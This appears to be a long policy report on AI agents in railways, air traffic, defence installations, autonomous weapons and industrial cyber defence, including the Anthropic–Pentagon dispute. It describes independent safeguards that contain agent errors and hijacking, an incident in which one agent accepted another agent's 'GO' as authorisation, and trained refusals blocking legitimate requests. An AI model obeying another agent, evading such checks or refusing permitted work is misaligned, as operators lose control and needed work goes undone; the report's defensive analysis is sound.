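Railways and air traffic services separated planning from safety long before they had AI. On a railway, dispatchers choose which train goes first, and separate signalling equipment checks whether the movement is safe. In aviation, traffic managers plan the flow of flights across a region, while air traffic controllers keep individual aircraft apart. An AI system that only plans can therefore make a bad choice without causing a collision, as long as the signalling equipment or controllers work independently of it.

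### How an interlocking checks a route

An interlocking is the equipment that keeps signals from giving two trains conflicting routes. It also controls the points, the movable rails that switch a train from one track to another. In the earliest interlockings, metal bars physically stopped a signalman from pulling two conflicting levers. Modern ones are mostly electrical or computerised, but they apply the same kind of rule.

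When a dispatcher or a planning program requests a route, the interlocking checks that the track along it is empty and that no conflicting route is in use. It moves the points into position, locks them, and only then clears the signal. If any check fails, the signal stays red. The interlocking rejects a request for a conflicting route whether it comes from a dispatcher, an AI agent or an intruder.

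New digital projects keep signalling separate from traffic management. A notice in the EU's tender journal, TED (2026), covers the rebuilding of the railway around Stuttgart. It lists digital interlockings, the European Train Control System (which supervises a train's speed and can brake it) and the traffic management system as separate items.

### A late train and a conflicting request

Suppose an express approaches a junction eight minutes late, and an AI agent reschedules the trains around it. At 10:04 the agent requests a route for the express into platform 3. The interlocking rejects the request because the route crosses the path of a regional train leaving platform 2, for which the points are already locked. The express waits at a red signal. The regional train clears the junction at 10:06, and the express gets its route at 10:07. The conflict delays the express by a further three minutes,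 or 1,200 passenger-minutes if it carries 400 people. The total delay is greater if another train is close behind.

The agent might instead try to cancel the regional train's route. If the train is already close to the junction, the interlocking turns the signal red but keeps the points locked until the train has had time to stop. An agent that keeps changing its plan could make drivers brake hard repeatedly, but it could not move the points under a train.

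The railway should log every rejected request. A rise in rejections would suggest that the agent is wrong about the state of the track, and engineers could investigate before delays became serious.

### Gridlock, cancellations and overrides

An interlocking checks each train movement without checking whether the next one will be possible. Suppose a single-track line has two passing stations, A and B, with two tracks each. An agent sends two eastbound trains into A and two westbound trains into B. Each train enters an empty track, so the interlocking allows all four movements. No train can then go forward, because both tracks at the next station are full, and staff have to back one train out.

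Conventional planning software could prevent this by keeping one of the four tracks free. If the free track is at B, an eastbound train moves into it, which frees a track at A for a westbound train. The check is harder on a large network, where dozens of trains may block one another in a circle.

The interlocking offers even less protection against mass cancellation, because an agent that cancels 300 trains makes no route requests for the interlocking to reject. Stopping every train also counts as safe, although passengers in a crowded train without ventilation may overheat or climb out onto the track. A policy gate therefore needs its own limits on how many trains the agent can cancel and how long it can hold a train.

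When signalling equipment fails, staff also need a way to move trains that bypasses some of its checks. At Bad Aibling in Germany in 2016, a dispatcher used a special signal that lets a train pass a red one, and two trains on a single-track line collided head-on, killing twelve people. An AI agent should never have permission to use such an override, because the interlocking can no longer block the agent's mistakes.

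### The 34,000-year test

An operator might ask why a good enough language model could not do the interlocking's job. At the highest integrity level in IEC 61508, a function that works continuously must have fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour. If failures occur at random at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *λ*, this probability must be no more than 5%:

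T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/10⁻⁸ = 3 × 10⁸ hours

That is about 34,000 years without a dangerous failure. If one failure occurred during the test, the total would rise to about 54,000 years.

Running many copies at once shortens the calendar time. Ten thousand copies would need about three and a half years, but all of them would have to run the same version of the model. If the supplier replaced the model every six weeks, it would take about 300,000 copies to finish before the next version.

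A simulator could supply the hours of testing faster than real time, but like grid simulations, it may leave out rare hazards. Testing the model for longer in the same simulator would not reveal them.

Taking a majority vote among three models would help only if they rarely failed together. Models trained on similar text may misread the same unusual track layout in the same way, so multiplying their separate failure rates would make the system look safer than it is.

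Engineers certify interlockings by analysis as well as testing. For each route, they specify which track must be empty, how the points must lie and which other routes conflict. Because the logic is limited and explicit, they can often prove mathematically that no sequence of requests will clear two conflicting routes. Many computer-based interlockings also run the logic on two or more processors and turn the signals red if the results disagree. Nobody can yet produce a comparable proof for a large language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. Using one for planning requires far less evidence, because a collision would also require the interlocking or another safeguard to fail.

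### AI dispatching on German railways

AI could help with planning on German railways. The network carries more than 40,000 train journeys a day on about 33,000 kilometres of track, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence in the Capacity and Traffic Management System*, which describes a planned system for the whole network. Changing one decision during a disruption can require changing many others, and dispatchers still do much of this work by hand.

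Germany's national rail company, Deutsche Bahn, already uses AI to advise dispatchers on some S-Bahn (suburban rail) networks. According to Global Railway Review, its Stuttgart tool runs simulations of several operating options at about 100 times real speed. Dispatchers can play each option forwards or backwards like a video and compare the effects on punctuality. If a fallen tree blocks a line, they can see 30 minutes of traffic under one option in about 18 seconds.

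Pitane Blue (2023) reports that the tool avoided 58,000 minutes of delay in 2022 on the Stuttgart, Rhine-Main and Munich networks. That is about 160 minutes a day across all three, a useful but modest gain. The figure depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the tool. DB could get stronger evidence by using the tool only on randomly chosen days and comparing punctuality with the other days.

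Another assistant, ADA-PMB, began a pilot on part of the Berlin S-Bahn in 2020. It moved in 2022 to the Frankfurt–Hanau line, where different types of train share the track, and later reached Stuttgart and Munich. Deutsche Bahn's *ADA-PMB & KI Dispo* (2024) reports a measurable reduction in delay and positive feedback from dispatchers. The software calculates a solution for the area and turns it into recommendations that a dispatcher can understand.

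ADA-PMB's solutions must also meet rules against discrimination. An agent told only to minimise total delay might always hold a small competitor's train so that a fuller DB train could pass. The interlocking would allow this, so the railway has to build fairness into the planning software or check for it separately.

Better dispatching cannot make up for a shortage of track. Only 60.1% of German long-distance trains were on time in 2025, down from 62.5% in 2024 and 74.4% in 2015 (Daily Sabah, *German railway punctuality deteriorated further in 2025*, 2026). The article attributes the delays mainly to construction work and overloaded hubs. The figures exclude S-Bahn trains, so they do not measure how well the S-Bahn tools work, but they show that much of the delay has causes that no dispatching agent can remove.

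### EASA's levels of AI in aviation

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by radioing instructions to pilots, and most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells the pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close. Regulators pay close attention to how work is divided between AI and people because aviation has no equivalent of a railway interlocking to block an unsafe plan before it reaches an aircraft in flight.

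The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) uses four levels. EASA did not provide the illustrations or the comparison with this reference's levels of authority.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Illustration | Nearest levels of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorting old radar records | Read |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Suggesting a route around a storm | Read, advise or draft |
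| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Setting the landing order while a controller watches | Act on approval or within fixed limits |
| 3 | Works with little or no human intervention at the time | Keeping delivery drones apart | Act within fixed limits or freely |

EASA considers machine learning harder to assure than conventional software. Engineers normally break a system's purpose down into detailed requirements and check each one, but they may not be able to describe a learned model's behaviour fully this way. The model's performance depends on its training data and can change after an update or under new operating conditions.

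Under one of EASA's principles, a tool may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose) if something independent fully verifies its output. This principle would have much the same effect as an interlocking. If staff rely on the output without such a check, the evidence required should rise with the risk. A person clicking "accept" would not necessarily count as a full check. EASA warns that having a human in the loop is not enough by itself, partly because people may trust a system too much or too little.

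The rules are unfinished. EASA published guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. In June 2026 it proposed a new version, open for comment until 12 August, that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. This technical guidance does not approve any autonomous system for use.

In November 2025 EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which would bring the AI Act's requirements into aviation through the sector's own rules. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to each part of aviation. A supplier that wants to sell a Level 2 system now can therefore see roughly what evidence EASA will want, but may have to redo some work once the rules are final.

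### The FAA's SMART system

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has put a planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) into service nationwide. It looks for congestion and suggests changes to routes and departure times, mostly before aircraft take off. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, is building SMART and a data platform for the FAA's command centre under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million.

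The FAA chose a task outside the safety function for SMART, its AI-supported airspace planning tool. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes a participant who said the project was not focused on "safety critical functions". CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026) reports that an FAA adviser called it a "bounded introduction", limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* reports that SMART cannot take control of an aircraft and that managers at each local facility can reject its suggestions.

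The FAA began using SMART around Washington, DC, on 21 September 2026. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch that the FAA would introduce it slowly. Seven weeks later it covered all 22 centres that manage high-altitude traffic, despite concerns in Congress about testing and oversight, which Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*.

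The first deployment helped reroute about 180 flights and saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each, according to FAA figures in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* (Davis, 2026). The total savings were 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons. If a minute of flight costs an airline $100, the time saved was worth $180,000, which is less than the contract costs per day.

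However, at the same assumed cost and saving per flight, national use would cover the contract with 200 flights a day, fewer than 1% of the more than 25,000 on a normal US day. The FAA would also have to count the pay of the staff who review suggestions around the clock and any delay that the reroutes caused to other flights.

House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. In their letter of 13 October, quoted in Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*, they complained that safety staff had little say in the system's development and only limited training. They also warned that it could hallucinate safety-critical information. This concern applies more to language models than to SMART, which uses predictive machine learning and, according to Davis, no generative AI.

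A wrong prediction can still affect safety. Suppose controllers can safely handle 15 aircraft at once in one block of airspace and expect ten. If SMART mispredicts a storm and routes eight more flights through the block, they would have 18 to handle. They could hold some aircraft elsewhere, but their workload would rise just as the weather got worse. Conventional software should check the total against the limit before a suggestion reaches a traffic manager, who may otherwise see only the faulty forecast.

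Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that the machine never makes a decision. This fairly describes its permissions, but such an arrangement relies heavily on the people who review the machine's suggestions. The FAA could show how well these reviewers perform by publishing how many suggestions they reject and what happened after they accepted the others.

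### Safe aircraft and cancelled flights

On 13 November, three days after SMART went nationwide, the FAA stopped departures across the United States for almost five hours. A telecommunications fault had disrupted 17 of the 22 centres. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and controllers and pilots brought them down safely with the radio and radar links that still worked, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day by one count and about 9,100 by another, but the stop did not cause all of these cancellations.

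The FAA and the supplier say SMART did not cause the failure. The FAA says excessive network traffic overwhelmed older equipment. Sources told CBS News that a network update had led to the outage, and the FAA found no evidence of a cyberattack (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026).

The ground stop is like a railway turning every signal red, except that aircraft already in the air cannot stop and wait. Controllers still need working radios, radar and enough staff to land them. On the day SMART was launched, a cable cut by a construction crew in New Jersey interrupted flights. Spending some of the AI planning money on a second communications route might prevent more cancellations.

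### Cybersecurity rules for US railways and pipelines

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates the cybersecurity of US railways and pipelines. It began issuing emergency security directives in May 2021, after a ransomware attack on a pipeline company, and extended them to rail that December. GAO counts five directives, which TSA has since revised and renewed. A government board ratified one of the rail directives in July 2024 (DHS, 2025).

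A pipeline company that TSA designates as critical must submit a cybersecurity plan for approval, carry it out and get approval for later changes, according to PolicyRisk (2026), a service that summarises federal notices. The company must also have an incident response plan and test it annually. TSA's directives for the most important rail and pipeline systems require segmentation, access control and monitoring. Segmentation is partly meant to keep OT working safely if someone breaks into the office network.

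In November 2024 TSA proposed replacing this series of temporary orders with a lasting regulation, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), which would require certain pipeline and rail companies to run cyber risk management programmes and report incidents. The rule was still a proposal on 26 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). The industry still has duties despite the delay. In April TSA was seeking comments on the reports it collects from surface transport companies, according to PolicyRisk's *TSA Seeks Feedback on Bus and Train Cyber Security Reporting* (2026).

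The Congressional Research Service adds that TSA's proposal is one of three overlapping cyber rules from the Department of Homeland Security, each with its own definitions and deadlines. A company that serves ports by rail might have to report the same incident in different ways, which would take staff away from dealing with it.

The directives matter most for an AI agent when a company connects it to its systems. Letting an agent send commands to a compressor station's SCADA host would probably change the measures in an approved plan, so the company should expect to ask TSA first. This may delay a useful project by months, but it also means someone outside the project looks at the new connection. TSA's rules, like the cyber rules for the grid, do not cover whether the agent makes good decisions.

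### Advice or automatic rescheduling

Once an interlocking protects against collisions, a railway can consider letting an agent reschedule trains without approval. It might let the agent change the order of trains at a junction or hold one at a platform for up to three minutes. The gate would reject plans that fill the last passing track, and it would limit the agent to 60 minutes of added delay an hour across all trains. The dispatcher would keep control of cancellations and overrides.

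Automatic rescheduling would reduce delay mainly when many things go wrong at once, because suggestions can go out of date before a dispatcher has time to review them. A train travelling at 120 km/h reaches a junction four kilometres away in two minutes. If a dispatcher receives five suggestions for that junction and needs 40 seconds for each, she can review only three before the train arrives. On a quiet line with one decision every ten minutes, waiting for her approval would add almost no delay.

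Agents save less staff than it first appears. Suppose a dispatcher can manage 60 trains by hand and 100 with an agent. If the agent fails during a storm, somebody has to manage the other 40 or stop them, so the railway needs a second dispatcher on call or a plan for running fewer trains. Using the agent only for advice avoids this problem but may add to the workload, since staff have to read its suggestions on top of their normal work.

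Neither arrangement solves the main shortage in air traffic, which is of controllers. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the FAA is short thousands of fully certified controllers, and SMART does not take over their job of separating aircraft, though fewer bottlenecks could make it easier. The controllers' union says it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and cannot yet judge the effect on its members.

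Dispatchers who rarely reschedule trains will get worse at it, and they will need the skill most when the agent fails. A railway could have them run a quiet shift by hand each month and practise major disruptions in a simulator. Dispatchers can also lose skill if they accept the agent's advice out of habit. Asking them to choose an option before they see the agent's would keep them in practice, though it would take some time.

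An agent that only gives advice leaves an attacker less to exploit. The railway can send train positions out to the agent through a data diode, and a hijacked agent could then cause harm only by persuading a dispatcher. Automatic rescheduling needs a path back into the traffic management system. With the limits above, a hijacker could add up to 1,080 minutes of delay in an 18-hour day, from which the railway could recover. If the agent's account could also cancel trains, the hijacker could stop the service. The interlocking should sit in its own network zone and accept nothing but route requests from that path, so that nobody can use the path to change the interlocking's program.

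Automatic rescheduling within such limits is easy to justify on a dense suburban railway with a well-tested gate. It is harder to justify for aircraft in flight, because a bad plan can overload the controllers who keep them apart. Departure times would be a better place to start, since an agent that delays a parked aircraft by up to five minutes has much the same safety margin as one that holds a train at a platform.

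## AI agents in defence installations and weapon systems

A defence department can use an AI agent to run the boilers on a base, write reports or help choose targets. Staff can usually correct a wrong boiler setting or report before it does much harm, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong target. Weapons also lack a simple safe state to fall back on when something fails, such as a railway's red signal. An air defence system that holds its fire may let a missile through.

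### Power, fuel and building controls on bases

Military bases have their own power lines, boilers, water pumps and fuel depots, which use much the same controllers as a civilian utility. An attacker who can cut the power to a radar can disable it without breaking into it. Even read-only access is useful to an adversary, since a jump in fuel pumping may reveal that aircraft are about to leave.

In October 2026 the NSA published an information sheet on zero trust for OT in national security and defence. Executive Gov reports that the sheet is mainly for owners of national security systems, defence department networks and military suppliers' networks. The NSA wants them to continuously verify workflows and communications, as well as users and devices. It warns that adding AI to OT creates new openings for attackers, who are also using AI to scout networks and develop exploits faster.

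Newer US documents may say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs executive branch agencies to make that change in official communications. The term covers the same technologies, so a rule on "super intelligence" in a pumping station may concern an ordinary forecasting model.

The NSA's sheet is advice, but the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has set requirements for its own equipment in *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, published in November 2025. The document contains 105 activities, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance*, with 84 forming the minimum level and 21 serving as longer-term goals. The department also contributed to CISA's voluntary guidance for civilian operators, published in April 2026.

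The requirements cover "non-person entities", a term that includes devices and automated software. An AI agent therefore has to meet the same rules as a controller or a bot, even though the requirements do not mention AI agents by name.

| Requirement | Effect on an agent that runs a base's boilers |
|---|---|
| Inventory | The base lists the agent and checks the list periodically |
| Certificates | The agent proves its identity cryptographically where the equipment supports it |
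| Deny by default | The agent reaches only the equipment the base has authorised, even over a direct cable |
| Behaviour monitoring | Software compares the agent's activity with its normal pattern |
| Configuration control | Only authorised individuals may change controller logic |
| Incident isolation | Staff can disconnect the office network, control room and controllers from one another |

The department also requires human approval for changes to network segmentation in OT. Software may change segmentation rules automatically on an office network, but in OT it has to queue the change and notify a person. An agent that needs a new connection from the boiler house to the fuel depot would therefore have to wait. The rule covers network connections but not the boiler's temperature, so each base still has to decide whether a person must approve the agent's set points.

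Isolated networks get no general exemption, because people carry laptops and storage devices into them. A base may drop an activity that does not apply to a system if it documents and reports the reason. It may also keep a break-glass procedure for returning to insecure protocols when a mission requires it. These exceptions are sensible for old equipment, but a base that uses them freely could formally meet the requirements while its controllers still accept commands from any sender.

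The requirements do not apply inside the boundary of a weapon system or of "defense critical infrastructure", which the officer or organisation responsible for the mission defines. For example, they cover the electrical distribution that powers a weapon but not its targeting or firing systems. The department plans separate guidance for both areas, and its general cybersecurity rules still apply there. But the detailed OT rules may leave out the equipment a mission most depends on.

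An agent on the covered side of that boundary could still do military harm by saving money. Suppose a base has an 8 MWh battery, and its radar and command post need 4 MW. If the grid fails and the main generator does not start, technicians need an hour to bring in another, so the base must keep 4 MWh in reserve. An agent that minimises the electricity bill would sell all 8 MWh every evening. The battery's own controller can prevent this by enforcing a minimum charge level. If each megawatt-hour would earn $100, the reserve costs the base a modest $400 a day, or $146,000 a year.

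### Office, maintenance and logistics agents

Most of the department's AI agents do office work on GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models. The platform had 1.5 million users in June 2026, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). By early July it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, claims that staff have built more than half a million agents. Another Google-sponsored Defense One page, *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, claims 1.7 million daily users, but the July figure does not show that these users are active every day.

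Many of these agents are probably little more than saved instructions. Executive Gov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* describes a tool that lets staff without programming skills build assistants for unclassified tasks, such as summarising action items and drafting award submissions. These tasks fall within the three lowest levels of authority. The published figures do not show how many agents can change a record or send an order.

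If security officers spent 30 minutes reviewing each of half a million agents, the reviews would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of one person's work. The department could instead make every new agent read-only by default and review only those whose owners ask for more permissions.

*All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a task force, led by Captain Ryan Hetrick, that builds agents alongside military units, including the 82nd Airborne Division. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Hetrick says that one agent cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15 and that another cut the time for an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Neither figure comes with an error rate or the time spent on checking. If an officer needs five minutes to compare the report with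 its sources, the saving falls from about 18.5 minutes to about 13.5, which is still worthwhile.

An office agent can affect industrial equipment without having access to it. Edwards reports that the department is piloting agents on parts of the "authority to operate" process, in which an official decides whether a system may run on military networks. If an agent wrongly describes a firewall as blocking all traffic to a fuel depot, an official who trusts the document might approve a dangerous connection. Someone still has to test the firewall, even if the agent saves hours of writing.

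If a maintenance agent reads vibration data and wrongly recommends replacing a helicopter's bearing, the error does little harm because a mechanic will inspect the part. If the agent can also mark the aircraft as fit to fly, an error may put a faulty helicopter in the air. Requiring a mechanic to sign off each aircraft takes a few minutes and keeps almost all of the agent's benefit.

Logistics agents may also reveal more than any document they read. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gives MeriTalk a hypothetical example in which an agent combines maintenance schedules, spare parts data, equipment readiness and deployment plans to identify the units most likely to be unready in the next 60 days. None of the four sources contains that assessment. Denying the agent one of the sources would prevent this, but logistics planners would also lose the answer they most want. It would be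 better to classify the combined answer higher than the inputs and let only planners ask for it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the US defence department's policy on weapons that can choose targets. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and the 2023 version still appears to be in force. Under a law passed in December 2023, the department must tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, but the public might not learn of the change.

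The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that steers itself to a ship that an operator has chosen is semi-autonomous.

The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Commanders and operators can exercise their judgement in advance, by deciding where, when and against what a weapon may act. A weapon used this way resembles an agent that acts within fixed limits, the fifth of the six levels of authority.

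Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request operator input. After a software change, developers must test it again to make sure its safety features still work.

Testing an AI-controlled weapon is harder than testing railway signalling, where many faults occur more or less at random. An enemy will search for a decoy that fools the weapon and then use it every time. Even a million successful trials are therefore weak evidence of how the weapon will respond to an untested decoy.

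The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it before fielding. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary may waive these reviews but not the separate legal review.

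Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior reviews. Neither do supervised systems that defend a staffed base or crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects such as missiles and not people. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons.

Software that only recommends targets also generally does not require the senior reviews, because a person selects the targets. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that humans made the final decisions when US forces used AI in the Iran war. That does not show how carefully they could check each recommendation. If an agent proposes 300 targets a day and a team has six hours to review them, the team has 72 seconds for each target. The directive sets no minimum review time.

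### Slow approval and lost engagements

Air defence is the clearest example of the military argument against having an operator approve every shot. Suppose radar detects 24 drones five kilometres from a base, flying towards it at 50 metres a second. They will arrive in 100 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds for each approval can authorise ten interceptions, so 14 drones get through unopposed. The base could add operators, but an attacker can add cheap drones faster than the base can train staff.

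Under the directive, the operator can already authorise the system to engage every object of a certain size and speed in one sector for the next ten minutes. She then makes one decision instead of 24, and she can still switch the system off.

A weapon also cannot always get permission in time to attack. An enemy may jam a drone's radio link, or a mobile missile launcher may drive away before the drone gets an answer. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft must not select a new target after it loses its link. Because of that rule, US forces will lose some engagements that an opponent without such a rule might win.

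Those who want slower decisions point to past errors. During the Iraq war in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew had little time to question it. Human approval does not always prevent such errors. In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, although the ship's instruments correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing.

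Limits on when and where a weapon system operates can prevent more errors than hurried human approval. Suppose a system wrongly identifies one friendly or civilian aircraft in 1,000 as hostile. If it operates all day beside an airport with 1,000 flights, it will fire on about one of them. If the commander activates it for an hour in closed airspace with five friendly aircraft, the chance that it fires on one of them is about 0.5%.

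Fast automatic weapons could also turn an error into a war. If one sinks a neighbour's uncrewed boat and the neighbour's system automatically fires back, both governments may be in a battle before either knows how it started. A delay before firing gives someone time to question the first report. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's warning of five American missiles was false.

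Enemies could also hijack an agent. The same model may run on thousands of weapons, so an enemy who found an input that changed its behaviour could try it against all of them at once. During the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, one agent accepted another agent's "GO" as authorisation. A weapon should instead require a cryptographically signed order from a named commander, and conventional hardware outside the model should check the signature.

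The argument that human review is too slow is strongest for intercepting missiles and drones, where existing systems already react automatically using radar and conventional software. It is a weak reason to put a language model in the firing chain, since the model would be slower than that software and easier to manipulate. Language models are more useful for planning, such as comparing routes for the next day's supply convoy. Planning usually takes hours, so a few minutes of human review would rarely lead to a lost engagement.

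### Britain's policy

The British defence ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its limits beforehand. The government has also said that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, a commitment absent from Directive 3000.09.

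British and US policy may differ little in practice. Both allow a ship to defend itself automatically against a missile while its crew supervises. In 2023 a House of Lords committee criticised the British government for lacking an operational definition of an autonomous weapon, without which it is hard to know what the government's commitment excludes. The US directive defines the term and lists the officials who must approve such a weapon, so it is easier to check whether the defence department has followed its own rule. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not settle which autonomous weapons member states' armed forces may use.

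### The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department

The US Department of Defense sets the limits in Directive 3000.09 for itself and can change them. In 2026 Anthropic, one of its suppliers, tried to keep its own limits on the department's use of Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That September, they began negotiating over the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department insisted on "all lawful uses". In a court petition reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

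The talks collapsed, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government has normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Emil Michael is the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the officials who review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. He made the department's case on CNBC on 20 November, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which are what the department and its suppliers do. He argued that a product they cannot use for the work they need is a risk to the supply chain.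 The department also feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform a task the department considered lawful and necessary.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company accepts that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions. He says the company's two exceptions limit broad areas of use and do not interfere with particular operations. In his view, today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company argues that the government punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

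These accounts differ on the facts as well as the principle, because Michael's list of forbidden uses is much longer than Anthropic's two exceptions. The two sides were close on autonomous weapons, however. According to Fox News, department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Anthropic wanted a limit that would still apply if the department later changed its position.

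The courts have so far split. Anthropic challenged the two legal bases for the designation separately. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had violated the company's right to free speech and struck down one designation. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the evidence for the government's actions "slim".

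On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on the company's actions, not its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions does not pose the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

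On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the government. The designation remains in force in the meantime, but that ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude. Michael said the department no longer uses it for "war activities". CNBC reported that US forces had relied on it in the Iran war even after the talks failed, which suggests it was hard to replace quickly.

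The majority's reading could matter to industrial equipment makers. According to Anthropic's petition, the judges read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic argues that this could bring every government contractor within a law aimed at hostile foreign actors. A turbine maker, for example, controls how its product works if it builds in a speed limit that the customer cannot override. The department could answer that an engineering limit protects the machine and does not restrict its lawful military uses. The boundary is less clear for a vendor that can disable an AI feature remotely. Such a vendor would be wise to agree in its contract on the conditions for doing so.

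A supplier can enforce limits on military use through a contract or by training the model to refuse some requests. If the military breaks a contract clause, the software keeps working and the supplier has a legal claim. A trained refusal takes effect immediately, but it may also block a legitimate request, such as a medical evacuation plan that mentions weapons. The military has good reason to find out about such refusals before an operation. It could test a fixed version of the model on its own computers and forbid updates during the operation, though it would then wait longer for improvements.

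A supplier's limits are weak protection when the customer can buy from another supplier. Edwards lists OpenAI, Google and SpaceX among the companies whose technology GenAI.mil already hosts, and the department can choose whichever supplier accepts its terms. Voters also have no say in a company's usage policy, which supports the department's claim that elected officials should decide. However, the department's own policy allows it to waive its senior reviews and rewrite the rules. Congress could put the requirements for human judgement, testing and review into law, so that they applied whichever model the department bought. Suppliers would then have less reason to add their own restrictions.

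## Automated cyber defence of industrial networks

Automated cyber defence is software that detects an intrusion and responds without waiting for a person, for example by closing a connection or quarantining a file. Antivirus programs and firewalls have done simple versions of this for decades. Some security companies now want AI agents to take over more of the response. In an industrial plant, that could mean letting agents interrupt the network that carries readings from physical equipment and commands to it.

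### The argument from speed

A defender who waits for approval may lose to an attack that lasts only minutes. Intruders in corporate networks took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first computer, and 27 seconds in the fastest case, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes*. Medairy and Turner (2026), in *Rewiring Cyber for AI Speed*, describe a simulation by their employer, Booz Allen. A conventional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to an incident commander's approval, but the automated attacker had full control of the office network within six minutes. In the firm's factory test, a model reached the control zone in about 16 minutes.

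Managers can authorise software in advance to close a vendor's connection under certain conditions, since a team cannot cut 45 minutes to six just by working faster.

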